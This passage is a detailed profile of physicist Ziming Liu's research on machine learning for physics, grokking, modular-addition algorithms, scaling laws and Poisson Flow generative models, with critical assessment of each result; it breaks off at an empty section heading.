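# Ziming Liu: physics training, doctoral research with Max Tegmark, and later career

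## Physics education, the route to MIT, and algorithms that find physical laws

Ziming Liu (刘子鸣) is a physicist who works on machine learning. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025 under the physicist Max Tegmark, and is now an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His interests, according to his staff page there, *Ziming LIU*, are "in the intersection of AI and science". He has used neural networks to look for laws of physics, and has also studied the networks themselves as a physicist would.

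### From Peking University to MIT

Liu studied physics at Peking University from September 2016 to June 2020. He described how he chose his field in the *AI + Science* interview by AIVO, which links the AI institutes funded by the US National Science Foundation. Everyone around him was looking for a research group, but he thought he was not smart enough for theory and too clumsy with his hands for experiments. That left computation, which he liked and did well. In 2017 he came across generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that compete in training until one produces realistic images. "It sounded like something that I could do," he said. He suspected there was not much left for him to discover in physics, but he did not want to give it up altogether, so he joined a group that applied AI to high-energy nuclear physics.

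After graduating, Liu spent September 2020 to February 2021 as a research assistant in the machine-learning theory group at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, according to his online résumé, and he started at MIT that February. He had applied to six physics programmes, and all but MIT rejected him. Few people then cared about the overlap of AI and physics, and few programmes took students who wanted to work on it. He says MIT would not have admitted him without the NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI).

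IAIFI is based at MIT. In an interview with MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS), its director described it as a joint AI and physics effort of MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts. Liu was a member from the first day of his doctorate, and by his account the institute does not assign research topics. He met most of his collaborators at its seminars, journal clubs and workshops. He gives the example of the eight-author 2024 paper on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs), a new network design. Sachin Vaidya and Marin Soljačić came from another group at MIT, while Fabian Ruehle and James Halverson came from Northeastern and knew Liu from IAIFI events.

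Tegmark advised Liu throughout and co-authored every paper from the MIT years described in this section. They began with AI for physics but later shifted most of their effort to AI itself. Liu told AIVO that they did so because they felt there was more left to do in AI than in physics, and that methods from physics were still useful for doing it.

Liu's thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science*, is dated September 2025 and divides the work into strands. "Science for AI" means designing networks, such as KANs, around ideas from mathematics, physics or neuroscience. "Science of AI" means investigating odd behaviour in existing networks, such as grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. "AI for science" means using networks to recover scientific structure from data. As a third-year student, Liu had used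 the same scheme on his homepage, with "physics" in place of "science".

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The standard simple kind is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each node of an MLP multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The outputs of one layer of nodes are the inputs of the next. Training begins with random weights. A computer runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. The aim is usually generalisation, which means good performance on examples not used in training. This procedure doesn't produce an explanation, so even a network that fits its data perfectly can leave a scientist with a hundred thousand numbers she cannot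 interpret. This is what Liu means by a black box in his thesis.

### Counting conserved quantities

The AI-for-science papers mostly deal with systems whose laws physicists already know, so readers can check the results against those laws.

Liu was already doing this kind of work as an undergraduate. When two heavy nuclei collide at close to the speed of light, particles spray out unevenly, and physicists describe the pattern, called collective flow, as a sum of sine and cosine waves. In *Principal Component Analysis of collective flow in Relativistic Heavy-Ion Collisions*, Liu, Zhao and Song (2019) tested whether an algorithm could find those waves without being given them. They simulated 2,000 collisions, counted the particles flying off in each of 50 directions, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which data points spread most.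 The resulting patterns closely resembled the textbook waves. The average strength of the largest was 0.0603, compared with 0.0608 by the usual method, though agreement was poorer for the weak ones (0.0026 compared with 0.0037 for the sixth). In *Robustness of principal component analysis on harmonic flow in heavy ion collisions*, Liu, Behera and colleagues (2020) found that PCA gives different patterns when the particles are weighted differently or the momentum range changes, and that correlations unrelated to flow can create a fake pattern larger than the genuine one.

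Liu next worked with Tegmark on conservation laws, which state that a quantity such as energy stays constant as a system evolves. *Machine Learning Conservation Laws from Trajectories* (Liu and Tegmark, 2021) presented AI Poincaré, an algorithm that counts a system's conserved quantities from a record of its motion, without using its equations. *Physical Review Letters* received the paper in November 2020, when Liu was still at Microsoft, and published it in May 2021 as an Editors' Suggestion, a label for papers the journal's editors particularly recommend.

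The idea is to count conserved quantities geometrically. Position x and momentum p fix the state of a weight on a spring (a harmonic oscillator), so every state is a point on a plane. The energy, ½(x² + p²) in convenient units, stays constant, so as the weight bobs, the point moves repeatedly around an ellipse (a circle in these units). The plane has two dimensions and the ellipse has one, so there is 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity.

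Four numbers describe the state of a planet orbiting in a plane, two for position and two for momentum. Its path through that four-dimensional space is again a closed, one-dimensional curve, so 4 − 1 = 3 quantities must stay constant: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the orbit's long axis. Liu (2021) used both cases as warm-ups in *Machine Learning for Symmetries and Conservation Laws*, a set of slides for a talk. In general, if N numbers describe the state and the trajectory fills a surface of s dimensions, the number of conserved quantities is n = N − s.

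Measuring s is hard. PCA on the whole trajectory fails even for a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve but spreads equally in two directions. A short piece of the circle looks like a straight line, but a piece that is too short shows only noise and the gaps between recorded points, so the scale must be somewhere in between.

AI Poincaré first rescales the data so that they spread equally in every direction. Any direction with no spread gives a linear conserved quantity, and the program removes it. Liu and Tegmark call the next step walk and pull. The walk displaces a point on the trajectory with random noise of a chosen size L, and the pull uses an MLP trained to return the point to its original position. The MLP can correct displacement off the curve but not along it, because a point moved along the curve looks like any other point on it. At best, the MLP moves the point to the nearest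 part of the curve. Repeating this many times from the same start produces a small cloud of points that spreads along the directions in which the system can move and hardly at all along the others. The program then applies PCA to this cloud and counts one conserved quantity for each direction with less than a tenth of an equal share of the spread.

Liu and Tegmark simulated five systems: the spring, the planet, a double pendulum, a charged particle in a magnetic mirror (a field that traps it) and three bodies moving in a plane under their mutual gravity. These have 1, 3, 1, 1 and 6 conserved quantities, and AI Poincaré found the correct number for each, with the clearest signal near L = 0.1. The supplement to the preprint, *AI Poincaré* (2020), reports that repeating the test from 100 random starting points on each trajectory gave the right count every time, after rounding, for all five systems.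 Among older methods, PCA on the whole trajectory found only the linear quantities, and a method based on fractal dimension got four of the five systems right after manual tuning. An autoencoder, a network that passes its data through a narrow middle layer, got all five right, but only with a cut-off that Liu and Tegmark set by hand.

To get formulas as well as a count, they used AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark that searches for an equation to fit given data. It recovered 10 of the 13 formulas. Four of those ten give the position and velocity of the three bodies' centre of mass, which are simple averages. The program missed the three longer formulas, which give the direction of the planet's long axis, the energy of the double pendulum in large swings and the energy of the three bodies.

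The approximate laws are perhaps the more interesting result. If gravity fell off slightly faster than the inverse square of distance, with an exponent of 2 + ε, the long axis of a planet's orbit would turn by an angle of roughly ε on each lap, so its direction could be treated as constant for only about 1/ε laps. AI Poincaré showed this breakdown in the data. For the double pendulum, AI Poincaré's count of conservation laws rose from 1 to 3 when both arms started at about 65 degrees. The count rose because the pendulum's orbit there is periodic, a closed curve, and not because it has extra conservation laws. Liu and Tegmark reasonably present this orbit as a discovery in itself. The count actually measures how tightly one recorded trajectory is confined, and it equals the number of conservation laws only when the trajectory eventually passes close to every state the laws allow.

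The test on known systems was fair as far as it went, because the program had no equations to work from, the right answers ranged from one to six, and a wrong count would have been obvious. But the authors chose their cut-off using systems whose counts they knew, and they judged a formula correct by comparing it with the textbook one, which doesn't exist for a system that nobody understands. A count of seven would strongly suggest that a seventh law exists, but someone would still have to find it. The check for overfitting was also rather weak. The pull network's error on the three-body problem was 0.0068 on training points and 0.0065 on held-out points, but the held-out points were every second point of the same trajectory, each with a training point on either side.

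All the data were also simulated, and so cleaner than laboratory data. Liu and Tegmark suggested trying voltages measured from a worm's neurons. Ha and Jeong (2021) developed a separate method at about the same time and, in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, ran it on the recorded motion of a real double pendulum.

At Microsoft, meanwhile, Liu had worked on the opposite case, in which energy is not conserved. Such failures can reveal something undiscovered, as when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit because the still-unseen Neptune was pulling on it. In *Machine-learning Nonconservative Dynamics for New Physics Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues fit two networks to a trajectory at once, one that can represent only energy-conserving forces and one that can represent any force. This split is not unique. The force on a spring with friction, for example,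 is −x − γv, where x is the displacement, v the velocity and γ the strength of the friction, and the unrestricted network could account for all of it. They therefore add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the size of the non-conservative part. The solution with the lowest loss then leaves only the friction, −γv, in the unrestricted network. In Liu's slides, a note on the formulas for this "new physics" begins "We cheated a little bit". The team had constrained the form of the conservative network, then fitted numbers within a given form instead of searching for a formula from scratch.

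### Symmetries that depend on the coordinates

A symmetry is a change, such as a rotation or a shift in space, that leaves a system's equations the same. Emmy Noether's theorem links continuous symmetries to conservation laws, so symmetries were a natural next subject for Liu and Tegmark. A symmetry can be hard to see in the wrong coordinates. The flow of the spring's states around a circle looks the same from every angle, but the symmetry is no longer apparent when the flow is drawn on a stretched and twisted grid. Physicists have traditionally found the right coordinates by inspired guessing.

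*Machine Learning Hidden Symmetries* (Liu and Tegmark, 2022), which also appeared in *Physical Review Letters* as an Editors' Suggestion, automated the guess. The user first writes the desired symmetry as a differential equation. For instance, if a quantity T does not change under shifts along the coordinate z, then ∂T/∂z = 0. A neural network then proposes new coordinates that can always be converted back to the old ones. Fixed rules rewrite the physics in the new coordinates, and the loss measures how much, on average, the result violates the chosen equation. Training lowers the loss by changing the coordinates. When the loss falls below 0.001, Liu and Tegmark assume they have probably found a hidden symmetry, and AI Feynman looks for an exact formula for the coordinate change.

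They tested the method on six examples in the preprint *Machine-learning hidden symmetries* (2021). Three were, as they acknowledged, simple motions that they had scrambled on purpose. In a fourth, small swings of a double pendulum, the method separated the motion into two independent oscillations, as a textbook would. The fifth was a formula that appears to describe an expanding universe but is equivalent to empty, flat space, an exercise that lecturers sometimes set in graduate courses. As a control, they also tried two values of the curvature for which this equivalence fails. The loss stayed above the threshold for both and fell below it only for the value that gives flat space. This control is more informative than another success would be, because a sufficiently flexible network might have "found" flat space in every case.

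The last example is the one that people remember. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild gave the formula for space and time around a black hole that does not rotate, and part of it blows up at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. It took physicists 17 years to clear up the misconception that something singular happens there. The fault lay in the coordinates. Liu and Tegmark's method arrived at a new time coordinate,

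t′ = t + 2M[2u + ln((u − 1)/(u + 1))], with u = √(r/2M),

where M is the mass of the black hole and r the distance from its centre. In these coordinates, which Allvar Gullstrand and Paul Painlevé had found in the early 1920s, nothing blows up at the horizon, and space at any one moment is flat, so that it looks the same after a shift in any direction. One can picture it as flat space that flows inward at the speed needed to escape.

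The comparison with 17 years overstates the program's achievement, though, because Liu and Tegmark told it which symmetry to look for, while Schwarzschild's successors did not know that there was one. They also used the known rotational symmetry to cut the problem from four coordinates to two, and they trained the network only on points outside the horizon. The method's main limit, which they acknowledge in the preprint, is that it can test only symmetries from a list that the user supplies. Within that limit, it does a job that used to take insight and returns a formula that anyone can check by hand. *New Scientist* reported on the work in 2022, according to Liu's *media coverage* page.

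### Quantities that experts had missed

Two later papers present methods for finding conserved quantities directly from known equations of motion. If the state x changes at the rate f(x), then a quantity H(x) stays constant exactly when ∇H · f = 0, meaning that the motion never has a component in the direction in which H increases fastest. In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022) trained neural networks to satisfy this condition and made sure that the resulting quantities were independent of one another. But training can get stuck, and a conserved quantity that exists only as a trained network is hard to interpret.

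Liu, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants*, therefore dropped the network almost entirely. The user gives their Sparse Invariant Detector (SID) a list of candidate terms, such as all products of the variables up to third order, and the method treats H as a weighted sum of them. The condition ∇H · f = 0 then becomes a set of linear equations for the weights, one for each sampled state, and standard linear algebra gives every solution the listed terms allow. SID then combines these solutions to make as many weights as possible zero, which keeps the formulas short. Finally, it discards any solution that is a function of the others, such as the square of the energy.

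One example is a model of three interacting species, whose populations obey ẋ = x(y − z), ẏ = y(z − x) and ż = z(x − y), where the dot means rate of change. The sum x + y + z and the product xyz stay constant. With 19 candidate terms up to third order, SID found four solutions and reduced them to these two. With terms only up to second order, it found the sum but missed the product, because xyz was not among the candidates. Liu and his coauthors conclude that people have to form the hypotheses, which SID then tests.

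Unlike the earlier papers, this one included two systems for which the experts did not have the full answer. One was a small tetrahedron of ideal fluid, which moves and deforms but keeps its volume. Specialists, including some of the paper's authors, had worked out 12 conserved quantities by hand and did not know whether there were more. SID found 14. The extra two come from the angular momentum of the tetrahedron about its own centre of mass, which cannot be calculated from the total angular momentum and the linear momentum without also knowing where the centre is. For the two-dimensional version, SID found 8, as the experts had, but in a simpler form. Liu and colleagues say that the new quantities were "somewhat expected in hindsight", and guess that people alone might have needed several more months to find them. The discovery is modest but secure, because anybody can check the formula.

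The other system was a simplified chemical model of how sunlight produces ozone, with 11 substances and 10 reactions. The model conserves carbon and nitrogen atoms. Liu and colleagues found a third quantity, a weighted sum of all 11 concentrations, that varied by less than 0.1 per cent in 995 of 1,000 simulated cases. It does not follow from counting atoms in the reactions, and nobody had designed it into the model. They ruled out that it was another form of hydrogen conservation, but could not say what causes it or whether it is exact or only a very good approximation. Counting it as a third conservation law, as the headline figure does, is therefore generous. The finding also concerns a simplified model, and showing that it holds in the atmosphere would take much more work.

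*From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) credits SID with recovering unknown laws when the equations and candidate terms are available, but points out that SID and related methods do not distinguish laws that hold everywhere from those that hold only in one region of the state space. It proposes enlarging the sampled region step by step to see which laws fail.

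## Theory and experiments on small networks: grokking, and the clock and pizza algorithms

Liu used neural networks as a tool in the conservation-law papers, and from 2022 also studied the networks themselves, starting with grokking, or delayed generalisation. A team at OpenAI had discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

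Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap round at 97 as hours wrap round at 12. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on half of all the possible problems and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the test half right.

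Liu came across the paper in a journal club. In *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, an essay on his website, he compares the excitement to that of a new particle, a "grokkon".

### How the numbers fall into line

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni, Niklas Nolte, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and Mike Williams looked for the cause of grokking in how a network represents numbers. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for an oral presentation.

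Their toy model learns to add the digits 0 to 9, which gives 55 addition problems if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as one. Each digit k has an embedding E_k, a point whose coordinates start random and change during training. The model adds the two points' coordinates and passes the result to a decoder, an MLP that has to produce the answer.

Suppose the training set includes 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so it also outputs 14 for 5 + 9. Four points that satisfy such an equation form a parallelogram. When all the possible parallelograms are present, the ten points lie in order along a straight line, evenly spaced, and the model can add any pair whose total appeared in training.

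Why would training produce parallelograms? If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder must give the same output for both. A decoder that never gives the same output for two different inputs can do this only if E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉. The team therefore left the decoder out and wrote an effective theory, a simplified description in which the points move so as to reduce

ℓ = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² ÷ Σ|E_k|²,

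where the average runs over pairs of training sums with equal totals. Dividing by the overall size of the embeddings takes scale out of the comparison.

This turns finding the minimum amount of data into a problem in linear algebra. Every pair of training sums with the same total supplies one equation. With enough equations, the points must form the ruler, and the whole line can only be shifted or stretched. With too few, other arrangements also satisfy the equations. The theory predicted that the chance of having enough equations rises sharply at a training share of about 0.4, or 22 of the 55 sums. In real training runs, the number of steps needed to form 95 per cent of the parallelograms also changed sharply at 0.4. More data made grokking faster, as predicted, but the step counts agreed only roughly with the theory, perhaps because it has no decoder.

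The agreement at 0.4 is good evidence because the team calculated the threshold from the equations alone. But that value is specific to a toy model with addition built into it and a table of ten digits. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) puts the threshold at about 0.25 for a transformer adding modulo 113.

In the 2022 paper, Liu and his co-authors also varied the decoder's learning rate (the size of each training step) and its weight decay (which shrinks every weight a little at each step), and found four types of outcome, which they called phases. In "comprehension", accuracy passes 90 per cent on both training and test examples within 100,000 steps, with fewer than 1,000 steps between the two. In "grokking", both pass, but the gap is longer. In "memorisation", only the training accuracy passes, and in "confusion", neither does. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation,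 and they concluded that it is a symptom of badly chosen settings. A decoder that learns much faster than the embeddings memorises the sums before the ruler can form.

They checked the idea on a transformer trained to add numbers modulo 53. Its embeddings showed no visible structure while it was memorising, and formed a circle when it generalised. Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay between memorising and generalising.

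Researchers still divide the problem in a similar way. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) splits grokking into learning a representation and learning a readout from it. The comparison with phases of matter is more doubtful. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, compares memorisation to a liquid cooling so fast that it sets as glass, and the later generalisation to the glass slowly settling. It found no entropy barrier between the two states in transformers doing arithmetic, which counts against theories that treat grokking as a first-order transition, like water freezing. Liu's four phases are only regions of settings defined by accuracy cut-offs, so this result does not contradict them.

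### The overall size of the weights

The parallelogram theory works only when the ideal representation is known, and nobody knows it for photographs or film reviews. *Omnigrok*, a spotlight paper at the ICLR conference in 2023, instead used the weight norm w, which every network has and which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks while holding the weight norm w fixed, by rescaling the weights after every step, and plotted the losses against w. The training loss is L-shaped, high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then falling to nearly zero and staying there as w increases. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm w_c. Above w_c, networks can fit the training examples in many ways, most of which generalise badly.

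A network that starts with large weights quickly reaches one of these bad solutions. Its training loss is then almost zero, so the loss provides hardly any push in any direction. What remains is weight decay, of strength γ, which shrinks the norm as w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt). The time to reach w_c is therefore

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

A network that starts at twice the ideal norm needs about 0.69/γ units of time to generalise, so halving the weight decay γ doubles the time. Liu says in his essay that this relation sounded "too good to be true". For a transformer adding modulo 113, it held over roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay. For images, it held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

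If large weights cause the delay, then enlarging the weights should produce grokking in ordinary tasks. The team tried three:

| Data | Network | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, images of handwritten digits | MLP, depth 3, width 200 | 1,000 of 60,000 | enlarged (9 times standard in the weight-decay test) | Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set |
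| IMDb, film reviews labelled positive or negative | two-layer LSTM, a network that reads text in order | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times standard | Fitted by step 100; generalisation began around step 1,000, without a sharp jump |
| QM9, properties of small molecules | graph convolutional network | 200 | 3 times standard | Test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 |

With standard starting weights, the review and molecule networks showed no such delay. Liu and his co-authors admit that the set-up "seems a bit artificial", and it does, because they had to throw away most of the data and start from weights that nobody would normally choose. The set-up also doesn't explain why arithmetic groks with standard weights, which they attribute to representations. With random embeddings, a network adding p numbers has to memorise on the order of p² separate cases, but with orderly ones only about p. Weights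 of a normal size for memorising the p² cases are too large once the embeddings are orderly. For handwritten digits, the raw image is already a decent representation, so the problem hardly arises.

In the reverse experiment, the team started the modular-addition transformer at 0.8 times the standard norm and held the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This is stronger evidence than the observation that the norm rises during memorisation and falls during generalisation, because the experiment intervenes on the supposed cause.

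It doesn't show that the norm is the only cause. Power and colleagues ran their division example with no weight decay at all, in which case the formula gives an infinite wait. The molecule network had none either. *Omnigrok* allows for "implicit" regularisation, meaning that something else in the training procedure favours simpler solutions, but this makes the theory harder to refute. Nor do all the rival accounts start from the norm:

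- Neel Nanda, who took apart a network that had grokked, told Quanta Magazine that a memorising circuit and a general one grow side by side. Regularisation eventually favours the general one because it does the same job more simply. This fits well with Liu's account.
- Microsoft (2024) presented slides in which early and late training favour different solutions. In their example the right answer depends on only three inputs, and only late training favours solutions that use few inputs.
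- Kumar and colleagues (2023) described a transition from "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features barely change, to "rich" training, in which they do. Wikipedia's article *Grokking (machine learning)* lists the initial weight norm as one of several things that can bring this about.
- *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reported grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, statistical models without a network's layers of weights. It calls the requirement that good solutions lie near a sphere in weight space too stringent.

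The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with *Omnigrok*. A large norm is evidently one way to produce grokking, and Liu and his co-authors themselves called the U-shape "empirically common rather than provably universal". Researchers are still studying the link between the norm and the representation, as in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), subtitled "Weight Decay induces Feature Learning".

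### Two ways to add on a clock

This work does not explain what a network computes once it has grokked. Nanda and colleagues had found that their transformer placed the numbers on a circle and added angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks seemed to use the same circle differently. Ziqian Zhong and Liu were equal first authors, and Tegmark and Jacob Andreas were co-authors. The paper was Liu's second NeurIPS oral.

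On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.

The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 270° + 150° = 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. A network holds only the coordinates of each point, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, so it has to use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. These require it to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other.

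The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle in the direction 210°. Other pairs with the same answer, such as 1 + 1 or 0 + 2, have midpoints in the opposite direction, 30°. All the pairs that add up to 2 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only needs to identify that line. It can do this by doubling the angle, because 210° and 30° both double to 60° (after removing the full turn), the position of 2. The network can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and an ordinary MLP layer computes absolute values easily.

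This method fails when the two points are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't use it to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but near-opposites cause almost the same problem. The strength of the pizza's signal is |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between the two points. Two numbers that differ by 29 are 177° apart, which leaves under 3 per cent of the full signal. The remedy is to use several circles with different frequencies, meaning that each spaces the numbers at a different multiple of the basic angle. On a circle that doubles every angle, the same two numbers are only 6° apart. When the researchers left a pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. It got 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent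 with all six, including the doubled ones.

They needed tests that would distinguish the algorithms without a full analysis of each network. The first test measures whether the network's score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, as it does in a pizza but should not in a clock. Their measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for a transformer with constant attention and 0.85 for a standard one. (Attention sets how much each input counts in a transformer. When this weighting depends on the inputs, it can serve as multiplication.) The second test slightly changes the embedding of each input and compares the effects on the score. The effects should match in a pizza, which takes the midpoint of the embeddings, and generally differ in a clock, which multiplies them. The similarity was 99.37 per cent for the constant-attention transformer and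 33.36 per cent for the standard one. The pizza formula also accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention transformer's scores on each of its three main circles, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, the team blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock, probably because width strengthens the MLP layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks appeared to run both algorithms at once, on different circles.

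Many networks used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Quanta Magazine reported that about 40 per cent of networks used one of the two algorithms. When a network does use one of them, Liu said, "it just happens that it finds something we humans can interpret".

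All the networks in the comparison got every held-out sum right, even though they did not all use the same algorithm. An interpretability researcher who works out how one network computes its answers therefore can't assume that a second, trained on the same data with slightly different settings, works the same way.

Later researchers have disputed the example. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) pointed out that Zhong and Liu's team had checked the angle-doubling step only by testing every input, without explaining how the MLP performs it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one general scheme, which combines partial information from each frequency to narrow down the answer. They allowed that the underlying circuits could still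 differ, as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded trained models from Zhong and colleagues' 2023 paper, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group together. A clock should produce the rim of a circle and a pizza a filled disc, but both models produced the disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs, and found that those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention. Neurons in the supposed clocks responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

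This challenge is serious because it uses the original models as well as a large new sample. If it holds up, the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 reflects a difference of degree within one algorithm, and the 2023 paper's main example fails. The paper's warning about accuracy still applies, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also had to look inside the networks to reach their conclusion. A fourth design, which keeps the two inputs separate rather than adding them, solved the same task with a doughnut-shaped surface instead of the disc. Whether that counts as a different algorithm depends on how narrowly the word is defined.

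### Skills in discrete pieces

Michaud led a 2023 paper with Liu, Uzay Girit and Tegmark, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which moved from arithmetic to language models. A neural scaling law is a regular relation between a network's error and its size, data or training time. The average error falls smoothly as networks grow, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud and his coauthors proposed that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first. If the k-th piece is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then a network that has learned n pieces has a remaining error proportional to n^−α, the sum of the contributions from all the pieces it has yet to learn. The average error can therefore fall smoothly even though the network gains each piece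 in a sudden jump.

They built a dataset to match, with 500 small logic puzzles of steadily decreasing frequency. Networks trained on it learned each puzzle abruptly while the average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data so that it would. The test on real language was weaker. They grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia language model into skill clusters, based on the weights that each prediction depended on. From the scaling of the Pythia models, they expected the cluster sizes to fall with a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but would also agree with many other theories. They called the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and most of the individual predictions they examined improved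 gradually.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the model predicts well how error falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace when training uses an adaptive optimiser, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Liu has since co-written a different explanation of scaling based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

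## Networks designed from physics, neuroscience and mathematics, and how they compare with standard ones

Liu has also helped design new kinds of network. One draws on electrostatics and another on the layout of the brain. A third, KAN, is based on a 1957 theorem. Liu told AIVO that KAN is the doctoral work he is proudest of.

### Images from electric charges

Diffusion models were among the best image generators in 2022. They learn to reverse a process that gradually turns pictures into random noise, much as ink spreads in water. Liu and his colleagues wondered what was special about diffusion, and concluded that another physical process would work as well. *Poisson Flow Generative Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used the motion of charged particles instead. Yilun Xu and Liu were equal first authors, and Tegmark and Tommi Jaakkola were co-authors.

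A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of N = 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of this space, and a generator has to produce new points in the same part. Xu and Liu's team treated every training image as a positive charge. They placed all the charges on a flat sheet, z = 0, in a space with one extra dimension, z. The electric field at a point x̃ is then

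E(x̃) ∝ ∫ (x̃ − ỹ) / |x̃ − ỹ|^(N+1) p(y) dy,

where p(y) is the density of images at y, and ỹ is the same point on the sheet. This is Coulomb's law for N + 1 dimensions instead of three.

A particle released just above the sheet drifts outward along a field line until it crosses a very large hemisphere. From that distance, all the charges look like a single point, so the field is equally strong in every direction. The particles therefore spread evenly over the hemisphere, whatever pattern they started in. To make a new image, the program picks a random point on the hemisphere and follows the field line back until z reaches zero.

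This would fail without the extra dimension. If the charges filled a flat disc and the particles could move only in its plane, every returning particle would end at the centre, and the generator would make the same picture every time. Nobody can calculate the field of all possible photographs, so the team trained a network to predict the field's direction, using large batches of training images to work out the correct directions.

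They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using the usual measure of quality, FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Poisson Flow scored 2.35 and ran the network 110 times per image. Diffusion models that add fresh randomness at each step needed 1,000 to 2,000 runs, and the best of them scored 2.20. The advertised speed-up of 10 to 20 times is relative to these models. Diffusion models can also run without the added randomness. The best of that kind built on the same network needed 134 runs and scored 2.86, so Poisson Flow's advantage over its closest rival was greater in quality than in speed. Poisson Flow also worked better with a weaker network, on which the non-random diffusion methods scored above 90.

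*PFGM++* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connects the two methods by adding D extra dimensions instead of one. Because the field is symmetric, the program only has to track the distance from the sheet, so the extra dimensions add almost no computation. With D = 1 the method is Poisson Flow, and as D grows towards infinity it becomes a diffusion model. A small D makes the method more tolerant of errors, but it also produces more extreme training points, which are harder to learn from. The best setting for CIFAR-10 was D = 2,048, which reached an FID of 1.91 with only 35 runs of the network, better than the best diffusion model at the time.

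Researchers have since used Poisson flow in medical imaging. In *Poisson Flow Joint Model for Multiphase contrast-enhanced CT* (2025), a model with D tuned to the task generally did better than models at either extreme of D. *FORCE-Interior* (2026) also applies Poisson flow to CT scans.

### Neurons with a place

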